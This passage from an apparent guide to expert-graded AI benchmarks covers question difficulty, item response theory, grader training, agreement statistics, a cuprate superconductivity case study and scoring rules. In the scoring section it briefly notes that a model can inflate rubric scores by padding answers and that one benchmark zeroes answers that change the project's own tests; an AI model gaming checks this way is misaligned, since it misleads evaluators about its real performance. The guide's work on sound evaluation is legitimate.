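Faulty questions also look difficult. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited several physics benchmarks and repaired or removed the faulty questions. One leading model's score on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, rose from 28.6% on 70 questions before the audit to 78.2% on the 54 that remained. Removing questions can't explain most of this rise, because the original score amounts to 20 correct answers, and 20 out of 54 would be 37%. Most of it must come from corrections to the questions, the reference answers or the grading, unless the researchers also ran the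 model differently. The same model's score on another benchmark, PRISM-Physics, rose from 7.5% to 84.8%. Anyone who took the original failure rates as a measure of difficulty would have concluded that these problems were far beyond current models.

### Where human and model difficulty differ

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models exam questions whose difficulty for students was known. On 667 medical licensing questions, the correlation between difficulty for students and for models was 0.13. The highest correlation, 0.39, was on mathematics questions from the SAT, the US college admission test. Among the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were solved by more than 90% of the models. The correlation is low partly because the models also solved most of the easier questions, which leaves few failures to compare.

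Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, avoided that problem by collecting the results of thousands of models, many of them weak, on six benchmarks. On ARC, a set of school science questions, expert ratings of difficulty correlated only weakly with difficulty for the models. On MMLU-Pro, the human measures mostly showed no correlation or a negative one. The number of steps in a solution was also unreliable, correlating with difficulty at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and at −0.08 on another.

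Some questions that are hard for specialists are easier for a model, partly because a model can recall rare facts that most specialists have to look up, as long as those facts appear often enough in its training data. The depth of the lake at Vostok is in many news reports, so a model may find that question easier than most glaciologists do. Questions about things that specialists learn by working in a laboratory and seldom write down are harder for a model than for specialists. For example, every technician may know which valve tends to stick, but the model's training data doesn't include this.

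Difficulty for a model can also depend more on a question's topic than on its level. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models averaged 60% on beginner French quiz questions, 52% on intermediate ones and 48% on expert ones, so the difficulty labels were broadly valid for models. But on the six topics where models did worst, they scored close to chance at every level, while five French speakers did gradually worse as the level rose. In a narrow technical field that rarely appears in the training data, a model may therefore fail questions that any first-year student could answer.

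Expert ratings can still be informative about large groups of questions. Philipp and colleagues divided 3,800 open-response clinical questions into four tiers by physicians' average difficulty rating. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 75.9% correctly in the easiest tier and 47.3% in the hardest. This study is the closest match to an expert-graded benchmark, since the models answered in free text and physicians judged the answers. But the physicians rated each question's difficulty while looking at the reference answer and five models' answers. A physician who has just read several wrong answers may well rate the question as hard, so part of the relationship between difficulty ratings and accuracy could be circular. Collecting the ratings before showing any answers would avoid this.

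### Bloom's taxonomy

Some teams classify questions by the kind of thinking they require rather than by difficulty. They usually use Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 classification of learning goals that runs from remembering facts, through understanding and applying them, to analysis and beyond. Teachers generally expect the higher levels to be harder.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, tested whether this holds for models. They took recommended practices from guides to teaching, diet and stroke care, such as starting a class by reviewing students' earlier predictions. GPT-4o mini then wrote short scenes in which someone fails to follow one of the practices, without naming it. Each scene led to four multiple-choice questions, one for each of the four lower levels of the taxonomy. The correct practice was the same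 in all four, and only the question and the wording of the options changed. Eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered 2,400 questions in each subject. Their average accuracy was:

| Subject | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 62% | 56% | 49% | 74% |
| Diet | 67% | 56% | 62% | 58% |
| Caregiving | 67% | 73% | 72% | 81% |

The models did better on analysis than on recall in teaching and caregiving, but worse in diet. Chen and colleagues conclude that models do not follow the step-by-step order of the taxonomy.

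The design of the questions offers a simpler explanation. The "Remember" question asks which practice the person in the scene has violated. The scene never names the practice, so the model has to interpret what happened, not just recall the practice. In the "Analyze" question, every option comes with its advantages and disadvantages, which gives the model more text to match against the scene. The results may therefore reflect how much the options helped, and they don't establish that analysis is easier than recall for models. The models tested are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

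Even with well-made questions, Bloom's taxonomy would be a poor measure of difficulty. Recalling an obscure number can be harder than analysing a simple case. On ARC, Kordi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between Bloom level and difficulty for models. The levels are more useful for checking that a benchmark includes different kinds of questions.

### Item response theory

A raw failure rate depends on who took the test. Item response theory, which exam boards use, tries to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the test-takers. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

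$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and $a$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. An average test-taker has an ability of 0, and each unit is one standard deviation. Kordi and colleagues and Li and colleagues used a simpler version, the Rasch model, in which every question has the same discrimination.

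Suppose a question has difficulty $b = 1$ and discrimination $a = 1.5$. An average model, with $\theta = 0$, answers it correctly with probability $1/(1 + e^{1.5})$, or 18%. For a strong model, with $\theta = 2$, the probability is 82%. If $a$ were only 0.5, the probabilities would be 38% and 62%, and the question would be much less useful for telling which model is better, although its difficulty is the same.

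With 70 questions and five models, the organisers have to estimate 140 question parameters and five abilities from 350 right-or-wrong verdicts. They have only five verdicts from which to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. If all five models fail a question, the organisers can tell that its difficulty $b$ is high, but not how high.

Five models are too few to estimate $b$ precisely, even under ideal conditions. Suppose the organisers already knew $a$ and every model's ability, and all abilities equalled $b$, where each verdict is most informative. The standard error of $b$ would be $2/(a\sqrt{n})$, which is 0.60 for $a = 1.5$ and five models. If the estimate is 1, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.2. An average model would answer the question correctly 56% of the time if $b$ were at the lower end of that interval, and 4% of the time if it were at the upper end.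 With 300 models, the standard error would fall to 0.08.

Chen and colleagues decided against the method because it typically needs more than 300 models with independent answers. Models also tend to make similar mistakes because they are trained on similar data, so 300 models provide less information than 300 students. Adding expert graders doesn't make up for having too few models. ALDbench had seven graders but tested only one model.

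Item response theory can help find bad questions in large benchmarks that a program can mark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond. On these questions, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models tended to choose the same option, which the answer key marks as wrong. Either that option is a convincing wrong answer or the key is mistaken, and only a specialist can decide which. Top scores are above 95%, so a handful of such questions could account for much of what the best models still miss.

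### What to report

Organisers should publish every rater's score for every question, with a code for each rater and a note of their speciality. An average alone hides too much, as two invented sets of ratings for the Vostok questions show:

| Question | Seven difficulty ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the age difference grow in cold periods? | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
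| At what depth did drillers reach the lake? | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The questions are equally hard judging by their average ratings, but the experts agree on the difficulty of the question about the cold periods and disagree on the one about the lake. This is probably because only some of them count a question as hard when it asks for a number that few people remember. If the two raters who gave a 5 both work on snow chemistry, their speciality may explain the disagreement instead. A large spread in ratings is a reason to review a question but not to delete it, since removing every such question would leave only the topics that all the experts know equally well.

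Difficulty and specificity need separate scales, as in ALDbench, because a single scale would hide the contrast in the table's last column. A third scale, for how rare the required knowledge is, would take little extra time and would distinguish questions about obscure facts from deep problems.

The report should also include the written description of each difficulty level and say whether raters had seen the reference answer, how many questions each rater skipped, and who wrote the questions they rated. It should list failure rates in a separate column next to the expert ratings, with each model's name and the test date. If a question's failure rate and expert rating differ sharply, a specialist should reread the question.

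## Having experts grade the answers

The organisers collect the models' answers and give them to the experts. Even careful specialists can mark the same answer differently, as the two glaciologists did with the Vostok answer. Good preparation removes most of the differences caused by unclear instructions, so that the organisers can study disagreements about the science.

### Choosing the qualities to grade

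Without guidance, experts mostly look for errors and omissions. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists assess a model's answers about the scientists' own papers. Three scientists helped sort the mistakes in 68 question-answer pairs into a list of 20 patterns, and ten others then assessed further answers. These ten noticed wrong and incomplete statements unprompted, but the list seemed to help them find subtle hallucinations and faulty citations that they had missed. Part of this improvement may have come from looking twice. Even so, citations should get their own mark if they matter to the model's users, because graders may not check them otherwise.

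Each extra quality takes time to grade, though, and experts agree much more on some qualities than on others. In *MATRI* (2026), three experts rated answers from a maternal health assistant. Their agreement coefficient was 0.45 for correctness but only 0.14 for communication quality, which covered tone, clarity and whether an answer was needlessly alarming. When agreement is that low, a mark depends mostly on which expert gave it. Three or four qualities are usually enough, and accuracy should be one of them.

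### Anchors and training

ALDbench described only the two ends of its scales, so each expert had to decide what a 3 meant. The remedy is to anchor every point on the scale with an example of an answer that deserves that mark. For accuracy on the Vostok question, the anchors could be:

| Mark | Example |
|---|---|
| 5 | The mechanism, the depth of about 100 metres and the gap of about 3,000 years are all correct. |
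| 4 | The answer has one small slip that would mislead nobody, such as a depth of 80 metres. |
| 3 | The mechanism is right, but one number is badly wrong, such as a depth of ten metres. |
| 2 | The air is younger than the ice, but the explanation is wrong, for example that air leaks in through cracks long after the pores have sealed. |
| 1 | The answer has the air older than the ice. |

One of the two glaciologists gave the answer with the ten-metre depth a 4, and the other gave it a 2. With these anchors, both would probably give it a 3. A written rule can specify how much such an error counts. The graders should agree on the anchors before they start grading. The best examples to use for the anchors are real answers from models that aren't in the test.

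For training, all the graders independently mark the same ten or so answers, compare their marks, and rewrite any rule they interpreted differently. They then repeat this with new answers. The training answers don't count towards any model's score, because the graders have discussed them.

The organisers should check the marks from this exercise rather than rely on graders to say they understood. For *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a team at the University of the Witwatersrand had experts fill in a long questionnaire about cancer papers. The team refined the questions in pilot sessions and gave the experts a video tutorial, but on questions that allowed several choices, the experts still picked opposite options, such as "appropriate" and "inappropriate" methodology. The team concluded that the question type had confused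 them and excluded all ten such questions from its comparison with the models.

### Blinding and sharing the work

Removing names from the answers isn't enough to blind the graders, because some systems have recognisable habits, such as a fixed opening phrase, a certain style of citation or a picture at the end. Someone who isn't grading can remove these features without changing the content, and shuffle the answers for each expert. Afterwards, the organisers can ask the graders to guess which system wrote each answer. With six systems, random guesses would be right about one time in six, so a much higher rate means that the blinding failed.

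The organisers also have to decide which experts grade which answers. Suppose five experts have to grade four systems' answers to 50 questions. There are ten possible pairs of experts. If each pair grades all four answers to five questions, every answer gets two marks and every expert grades 80 answers, which takes 20 hours at 15 minutes per answer. A strict pair lowers the marks of all four systems on its questions, so it doesn't favour any of them. Each expert also shares 20 answers with every colleague, which is enough to notice that someone is unusually strict.

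Grading takes less work if the experts overlap on only some of the answers. In MATRI, all three experts rated 18 of the 59 answers, two rated another 25, and one rated the remaining 16. If the organisers choose the shared answers at random, they can measure agreement on those answers and assume that it holds for the rest.

Planting errors is a good way to check the graders. EngTrace is a benchmark of engineering calculations that Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) first presented in *EngChain*. They had 15 experts review its problems before using them, three for each of five branches of engineering. Each expert received 30 problem templates and four faulty ones, which contained errors such as a wrong constant or sign. The experts knew there were planted errors but not where, and they rejected the faulty templates in all 60 cases. Organisers can test graders in the same way by changing one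 number in a good answer and seeing which graders notice.

### Six systems on superconductivity

Guo and colleagues organised blind grading of answers about cuprates, which are copper-oxide materials. Some cuprates conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures up to about −140 °C, while traditional superconductors must be far colder. Physicists discovered this in 1986 and still disagree about how it works. The team posted its preprint in November 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the study in 2026.

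The panel had 12 experts. On their advice, the team chose 15 review articles, collected the papers cited there, and added 28 recent experimental papers, for a total of 3,279. A language model sorted these by title and abstract, and the 1,726 it classified as experimental became the study's library. The panel also wrote 67 questions with answers. Some ask for a single number, such as the number of charge carriers at which one cuprate's electronic structure changes, while others ask for the evidence behind a disputed theory.

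Four of the six systems could search the web: ChatGPT with GPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced 1.5 Pro. The other two drew on the library. One was NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions from documents the user supplies. The other was a custom system that looked up relevant passages and figures, then used Gemini 1.5 Flash to write an answer from the passages.

Nine experts, each with a subset of the questions, graded the answers blind. They gave 0 for bad, 1 for OK and 2 for good on four qualities:

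- Balanced perspective: the answer presents the different views where physicists disagree.
- Factual comprehensiveness: it leaves out no known experimental facts.
- Succinctness: it is brief and clear.
- Support by evidence: it cites trustworthy experiments.

Two experts also graded the relevance of the images from Perplexity and the custom system, the only systems that regularly supplied any. Guo and colleagues kept only the grades of experts who had marked all six systems on the same question and quality. This was a good decision because a system could otherwise have gained from lenient graders.

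The table summarises the significance tests for the text answers, with a p-value below 0.05 as the threshold.

| Quality | NotebookLM compared with the web systems | Custom system compared with the web systems |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced perspective | Better than all four | Better than Perplexity and Claude |
| Comprehensiveness | Better than all four | No significant differences |
| Succinctness | Different from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude | No significant differences |
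| Support by evidence | Better than all four | Better than Claude, but apparently worse than the other three |

For images, the custom system did better than Perplexity, which had returned sketches and artistic renderings from the web.

It is unclear whether NotebookLM was the most or the least succinct system. The preprint describes it as marginally better than the others, but *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, Venugopalan and Kim's (2026) article for Google about their own study, calls it the least succinct. The p-values are consistent with either description. NotebookLM seems more likely to have been the least succinct, because one of its published answers runs to well over 600 words although the question asked for a concise reply.

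### The failures that the panel described

The physicists were surprised by how competent the systems were. All six answered the question about the number of charge carriers satisfactorily, but they had trouble with questions that required them to connect results from different experiments.

One question asked for the evidence that a quantum critical point (a phase transition at absolute zero) explains the behaviour of cuprates. The panel expected ten kinds of evidence, and the best answers covered only a few. Some of the papers left out of the answers were in the library but didn't mention quantum critical points by name. An expert knows that a low-temperature peak in the specific heat bears on the theory, but the systems seemed to look for matching words.

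The systems also had trouble tracking how findings changed over time. In an answer about how electrons pair up in cuprates, NotebookLM cited early evidence for one type of pairing in certain materials, although later papers in the library had overturned it. The same answer attributed a finding about pairing to neutron scattering. According to the panel, neutron scattering doesn't measure this, and none of the cited papers mentions it. Two of the answer's references were not about cuprates.

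The web systems often cited popular articles and unreviewed preprints, and sometimes presented speculation as accepted science. The systems that supplied figures chose them mostly by their captions and could not read the data in them. When asked about the size of the magnetic vortices in these materials, neither found the well-known image that shows a halo about 100 ångströms (10 nanometres) across. The panel also noted that the answers usually sounded authoritative, so a newcomer would have no warning of the mistakes.

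The experts recorded these failures in comments because the rubric had no mark for accuracy. The false statement about neutron scattering could lower an answer's evidence mark, but an error with good citations might not lower any mark. Venugopalan and Kim write that the systems with curated references gave "more accurate" answers, a claim the grades can't directly support.

### Did the curated library help?

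Guo and colleagues conclude that grounding the answers in expert-selected literature improved them. NotebookLM's results fit this conclusion, but most of the custom system's results don't, even though it used the same library. On comprehensiveness, the custom system did not differ significantly from any of the four web systems (p-values from 0.14 to 0.62).

In the grades for evidence, the custom system differs significantly from all three web systems (p < 0.05), but it almost certainly scored lower than they did. NotebookLM's lead over the custom system has a p-value of about 0.0000002, while its leads over ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini have p-values between 0.01 and 0.04. Each comparison uses the same number of grades, so the custom system must have been further behind NotebookLM than those three were. The preprint's abstract nevertheless credits both library systems with outperforming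 the others, particularly in giving comprehensive and well-supported answers.

The two systems had the same papers but differ this much, so something other than the papers must matter a great deal. Guo and colleagues plausibly blame the custom system's simple method of finding passages, but then they can't attribute NotebookLM's lead to the papers alone.

The instructions could also explain NotebookLM's lead. Guo and colleagues told it to summarise the "major different perspectives", prefer experimental sources, give numerical results for each view and write for a reader with a PhD in physics. They also gave it a list of materials and technical terms. The custom system's instructions also asked for different points of view, but the paper describes no comparable instructions for the web systems. The experts gave points for balanced perspective, where NotebookLM's lead was clearest. ChatGPT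 might have scored much higher on balance if its prompt had included one sentence asking for different views.

Access may also have mattered. Only 765 of the 1,726 papers in the library were openly available, and the team got the other 961 from publishers. The library systems could therefore use hundreds of papers that a web search might not have opened. This would be an advantage for users, but it comes from access to paywalled papers rather than expert selection.

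NotebookLM is also a Google product, and many of the study's authors worked at Google. Blind grading limits how much this could bias the marks, but it doesn't prevent bias in the choice of systems, prompts and qualities to grade. Graders may also have been able to identify NotebookLM, since its published answers open by referring to "the provided sources", which web systems would have no reason to write.

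A smaller problem is that Guo and colleagues compared systems with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the grades of two systems together and checks whether one system's grades tend to rank higher. The test treats the two sets of grades as unrelated, even though the same expert graded both systems' answers to each question. Some questions are hard for every system and some experts are strict with all of them, so the paired grades are probably correlated. An unpaired test counts this shared variation as noise, which usually makes it too cautious.

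Suppose the paired grades correlate at 0.5. Pairing then multiplies the standard error of a difference by $\sqrt{1 - 0.5}$, or 0.71. On comprehensiveness, the comparison between the custom system and Gemini has a p-value of 0.14, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. With pairing, the difference becomes 2.1 standard errors, and the p-value falls to about 0.04. But Gemini appears to be better here, so the correct test could weaken the case for the library. Repeated grades from the same experts contain less information than the test assumes, so correcting for them would raise the p-values. NotebookLM's largest leads would probably remain significant after both corrections.

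A fair test would give one model the same instructions twice, once with the library and once with web search. The experts would grade both sets of answers blind.

The ranking is out of date because all six systems have changed greatly since December 2024. Even before the preprint appeared, some panel members had noticed that newer versions wrote better text but still had trouble finding data plots. The questions and the list of failures remain useful, since anyone can use them to check whether a current model still misses papers that lack the right keyword. Guo and colleagues don't report how well the nine experts agreed.

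### Working out kappa

Kappa can differ widely between two sets of answers even when the raw agreement is the same. Suppose two experts accept or reject 100 answers from a weak model and 100 from a strong one:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 45 | 88 |
| Only the first accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Both reject | 45 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
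| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

For the strong model, each expert accepts 93 answers and rejects 7. If they decided independently, both would accept $0.93 \times 0.93 = 86.5\%$ of the answers and both would reject $0.07 \times 0.07 = 0.5\%$. Chance agreement is therefore 87%, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.87}{1 - 0.87} \approx 0.23$$

The experts disagree about ten answers in each column. For the weak model, they still mostly agree on which answers are good and which are bad. For the strong model, at least one expert rejected 12 answers, but both rejected only two of those. The low kappa is a legitimate concern when the purpose is to find the bad answers, but it matters much less for estimating the share of good answers, which both experts put at 93%.

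Gull and colleagues ran into this problem when three experts each judged 30 templates for their electrical engineering questions. Only 5 of the 90 decisions were rejections. All three experts agreed on 27 templates (90%), but Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea to more than two graders, was 0.365. The published totals show that two templates were each rejected by two experts, a third was rejected by one, and none was rejected by all three.

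For such cases, Gull and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently. Its estimate is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of rejections, and this is small when nearly all decisions are the same. Here $\pi$ is 5/90, so chance agreement is about 0.10. Average pairwise agreement between the experts was 0.933, so AC1 is about 0.93. The same 90 decisions therefore look excellent or poor depending on the coefficient. Organisers should also publish the counts so that readers can see why.

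For marks from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa corrects this:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of answers to which the first expert gives $i$ and the second gives $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A difference of four marks counts 16 times as much as a difference of one mark. The MATRI figures use this measure. If experts skip some answers, organisers can use Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for missing marks.

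### How well experts agree in practice

Measured agreement varies enormously:

| Study | What the experts judged | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Gull and colleagues | Final answers to engineering problems | 0.97 |
| Gull and colleagues | Intermediate results | 0.88 |
| Gull and colleagues | Steps of reasoning | 0.78 |
| *MATRI* | Correctness of health answers | 0.45 |
| Witwatersrand cancer-paper study | Multiple-choice items about research papers | 0.34 |
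| *MATRI* | Communication quality of health answers | 0.14 |

When physicians judged whether clinical answers were correct for Philipp and colleagues, their agreement fell in between, with average kappas of 0.56 to 0.66. The studies use different coefficients and have different proportions of good answers, so small differences in agreement between them mean little, but the gap between 0.97 and 0.34 is too large to explain this way.

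For the EngTrace figures, five models each answered 60 problems, and three experts from the relevant branch labelled every response blind. They judged the final answer, the intermediate results and each step of the reasoning. Agreement was 0.97 on final answers but 0.78 on steps, with the same experts grading the same responses. Steps are harder to judge because they may take an unusual but valid route, while a final answer is a number or formula that an expert can compare with a known solution.

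The Witwatersrand experts had a much less definite task. Seven specialists in fields such as oncology and virology assessed 24 papers on whether a virus related to one in mice causes breast cancer in humans. Three experts assessed each paper. The team chose this question because it is open and the evidence conflicts. The experts judged papers, not models' answers, but the work is similar to grading answers in an unsettled field. They had to decide, for example, whether a sample was large enough and whether a finding met a given criterion for showing that the virus causes cancer.

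The team found the coefficient of 0.34 misleading, because at least two of the three experts gave the same response on 310 of the 336 items, or 92%. It therefore replaced the coefficient with its own measures. But two out of three is an easy standard to meet. If three people choose at random among four options, at least two of them will match with probability

$$1 - \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2}{4} = 62.5\%$$

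With only two options, at least two of the three experts always agree. The coefficient may be low partly because of items on which nearly everyone chose the same option, as in the kappa example. Even so, the experts were much less consistent than the 92% suggests.

### Error or open question?

To tell a grader's mistake from an unclear rubric or a divided field, the organisers have to ask the experts for their reasons.

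Gull and colleagues did this systematically. After the first round, the experts wrote a reason for each of the 1,042 times they had labelled a step incorrect. They then judged seven responses again without seeing their earlier labels, and blindly relabelled the 255 steps they had disagreed on. An expert's two sets of labels agreed at 0.83. Experts can't be expected to agree with each other much more than with themselves, and their agreement with each other on reasoning steps was 0.78, so most of the disagreement was probably ordinary inconsistency rather than real differences of opinion.

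In other cases, the problem is the instructions. In the astronomy pilot *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an expert and a non-expert judged whether research questions had been "substantially resolved", and their kappa was only about 0.2. The researchers suspect that the two differed in how sceptical they were, and that the instructions did not specify how much evidence was enough. A definition with a few worked examples might have solved this problem, but more expertise in astronomy would not have.

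Experts may rarely contradict each other directly, even in an unsettled field. The Witwatersrand experts gave three different responses on 26 of the 336 items, mostly about the criteria for causing cancer, sample size and whether the results applied to African populations. They directly contradicted each other on only four items, where one expert concluded that a paper supported a criterion and another concluded that it refuted it. Most disagreements about the criteria arose because the experts interpreted them differently. In their written answers, the experts often named different strengths and weaknesses without contradicting each other. The team combined all three answers into one reference, which was sensible, because a model shouldn't lose marks for mentioning a limitation that only one expert mentioned.

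To find the cause of a disagreement, the organisers can show each expert the other's reasons, without a name, and ask for a second mark:

- If one expert says "I missed that" and changes the mark, it was a slip.
- If they agree on the facts but not on how serious the error is, the rubric needs a rule. The ten-metre depth in the Vostok answer is such a case.
- If both cite published evidence and keep their marks, the question is probably open.

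Patterns across questions also help distinguish slips from disputes between two schools, because slips are scattered, while a dispute repeatedly puts the same experts on the same sides. In the earlier example about ice-age temperatures, experts who trust the traditional isotope method would mark an answer of 12 °C correct, and supporters of the newer reconstructions would mark it wrong. If the first group gives an answer 5 and the second gives it 1, the average of 3 matches neither group's opinion. The organisers should report the two groups' marks separately and add the question to the contested set.

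A majority vote is a bad way to settle disagreements between expert graders, because in a narrow field the outvoted expert may be the only one who works on the exact subject of the question. It is better to ask for a source and let another specialist decide, with "unresolved" as a permitted verdict.

The published data should include the experts' first marks, their final marks and the reasons for any change, so that readers can check whether one persuasive expert accounts for most of the changes. Agreement coefficients should be calculated from the first marks, because experts who have talked until they agree will show high agreement.

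## Turning grades into scores and comparisons

After experts grade the answers, the organisers have to turn the grades into one score per model. Different scoring methods can produce different winners, as happened with Nuclear QA, which Acharya and colleagues built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in 2023.

### Nuclear QA's two winners

Experts wrote the 100 questions and labelled 31 easy, 33 medium and 36 hard. Three quarters need an answer of only a few words, and the rest need more reasoning. The team rejected automatic marking because a program that counts matching letters would give half marks for "H" instead of "He" as the symbol for helium, even though H is the symbol for hydrogen.

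One expert graded all the answers on a five-step scale and had no prior expectation about which model would do best. The four models were small even for 2023 and are now outdated. Llama 2 had 7 billion parameters, Galactica 1.3 billion, and Flan-T5 and UnifiedQA 770 million each.

| Model | Mean | Correct (5) | Partially correct (4) | Wrong but related (3) | Unrelated but nuclear (2) | Nonsense or off-topic (1) |
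|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 3.09 | 13 | 13 | 50 | 18 | 6 |
| Llama 2 | 2.90 | 27 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 32 |
| Galactica | 2.84 | 16 | 13 | 29 | 23 | 19 |
| UnifiedQA | 2.02 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 48 | 32 |

The means for Llama 2 and Flan-T5 are

$$\frac{27\cdot5+10\cdot4+21\cdot3+10\cdot2+32\cdot1}{100}=2.90$$

$$\frac{13\cdot5+13\cdot4+50\cdot3+18\cdot2+6\cdot1}{100}=3.09$$

Flan-T5 has the higher mean score, although Llama 2 gave twice as many correct answers. Almost half of Flan-T5's 309 points come from answers that were wrong but on the right topic. Acharya and colleagues therefore ranked the models by their number of fully correct answers, like countries in an Olympic medal table. This ranking puts Llama 2 first and Flan-T5 third.

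The medal rule is better than the mean for factual questions. The mean gives three points out of five for a wrong atomic number, and it counts the step from nonsense to an unrelated answer the same as the step from partially correct to correct. But the medal rule ignores Llama 2's 32 nonsensical answers. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a partially correct one earns half a point. Llama 2 then leads Flan-T5 by 32 to 19.5, but Flan-T5 overtakes it if each nonsensical answer loses more than about half a point.

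However, an on-topic answer with a wrong number is more likely to mislead someone than nonsense is, so it may be the better thing to penalise. Flan-T5 gave the most answers of this kind, whereas some of Llama 2's answers were invented online conversations, which no engineer would mistake for advice. The organisers should decide what counts as a serious error before they see any grades, because afterwards they could choose a rule that favours the model they prefer.

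### Partial credit and fatal mistakes

A benchmark can set a pass mark, such as the 70% in LifeSciBench, and report the share of answers that reach it. This share is easier to interpret than a mean, but an answer with 69% of the points counts the same as one with 10%. Liu and colleagues also report the mean percentage of points, weighting every task equally. Pooling the points across tasks would have given more weight to tasks with long rubrics.

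Neither number reveals whether an answer contains a mistake that makes it useless. One of the ALDbench questions is how to grow aluminium oxide by ALD. Suppose an expert grades two answers with this invented rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names trimethylaluminium and water | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives a workable temperature, such as 200 °C | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Gives the growth per cycle, about 0.1 nm | 3 | 3 | 0 |
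| Explains why the growth limits itself | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Includes flushing the chamber between the two gases | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 16 (80%) | 13 (65%) |

Answer A recommends leaving out the flushing to save time. The gases would then mix and react continuously, and the user could no longer control the thickness by counting cycles. Answer B only leaves the user with two numbers to look up, yet it scores 15 points lower and fails at a pass mark of 70%. Other rules give different results:

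| Rule for the bad advice | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra penalty | 80% | 65% |
| Deduct 2 points | 70% | 65% |
| Cap the score at 60% | 60% | 65% |
| Set the score to zero | 0% | 65% |

A deduction changes which answer ranks higher only if it is larger than the answer's lead on the other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a model can also make up for a deduction by adding more content that earns points. Capping the score or setting it to zero prevents this. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, caps the score, for example at 60%, if an answer fails an essential criterion. It sets the score to zero if the answer breaks a basic rule, such as the rule against changing the project's own tests.

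*KWBench* (2026), a test of professional office work, is stricter. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion gets zero, and any other answer gets

$$0.40 + 0.35\,g + 0.25\,i$$

where $g$ and $i$ are the shares of "good-to-have" and "ideal" criteria that it meets. The reasoning is that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well someone has written it up.

A system can earn much of the partial credit without reaching the right answer. In *scBench-Long*, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents raw data from studies of individual cells. A program checked the agents' final conclusions, and automated graders scored the steps of each analysis with a rubric. Runs that reached the wrong conclusion still earned 58.7% of the rubric points on average, compared with 75.9% for successful runs. The best system reached the right conclusion in only 25.4% of its runs.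 Diks and colleagues acknowledge that some conclusions marked wrong may have been valid but missing from the answer key.

Zeros also have a drawback, since a grader's mistake on one mandatory criterion can give the whole answer a zero. They are best kept for a few errors that the question writer can name in advance, with a second expert checking each case. Organisers should also publish the share of answers with a fatal error, so that readers can apply a different penalty.

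With holistic grades, the anchors can also limit the score of an answer with a decisive error. *LabOPBench* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory decisions, grades answers from 0 to 3 and gives a 2 to an answer whose core judgement is correct but incomplete. An answer with a decisive error can't get a 2, however much else it gets right.

### Averaging over graders

If each expert grades different answers, the result also depends on how the organisers average the grades. Suppose one expert grades a model's answers to four questions, and a second expert grades only the fourth:

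| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Expert's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Second expert | – | – | – | 2 | 2.0 |

- Averaging by review gives 20/5, or 4.0.
- Averaging by expert gives (4.5 + 2.0)/2, or 3.25.
- Averaging by question gives (5 + 5 + 4 + 3)/4, or 4.25.

ALDbench averaged by expert, which in this example would give the second expert's single grade as much weight as the other four grades together. Averaging by question is usually best, because the score should describe performance over the questions and not depend on how many people chose to grade each one. But it doesn't correct for some experts grading more strictly than others. If only the second expert had graded question 4, the model would have lost half a point just because that expert is stricter.

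Letting experts choose which answers to grade can also bias the scores, because they may skip answers they find hard to judge or prefer those with interesting mistakes. In ALDbench, a preference for easy questions can't have mattered much. If half of the reviews had been on harder questions instead of 31%, the share of quality grades of 4 or 5 would have fallen only from 58% to 55%. A preference for answers with visible mistakes could have had a larger effect, but readers can't check this from the published totals. When a test compares several models, experts should choose questions before seeing any answers and then grade every model's answer to each question they chose.

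The analysis should also track which rater graded each item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that using separate groups of raters for separate batches of items increases overall variance. Significance tests that ignore each rater's grading habits make differences look more certain than they are.

### The margin of error

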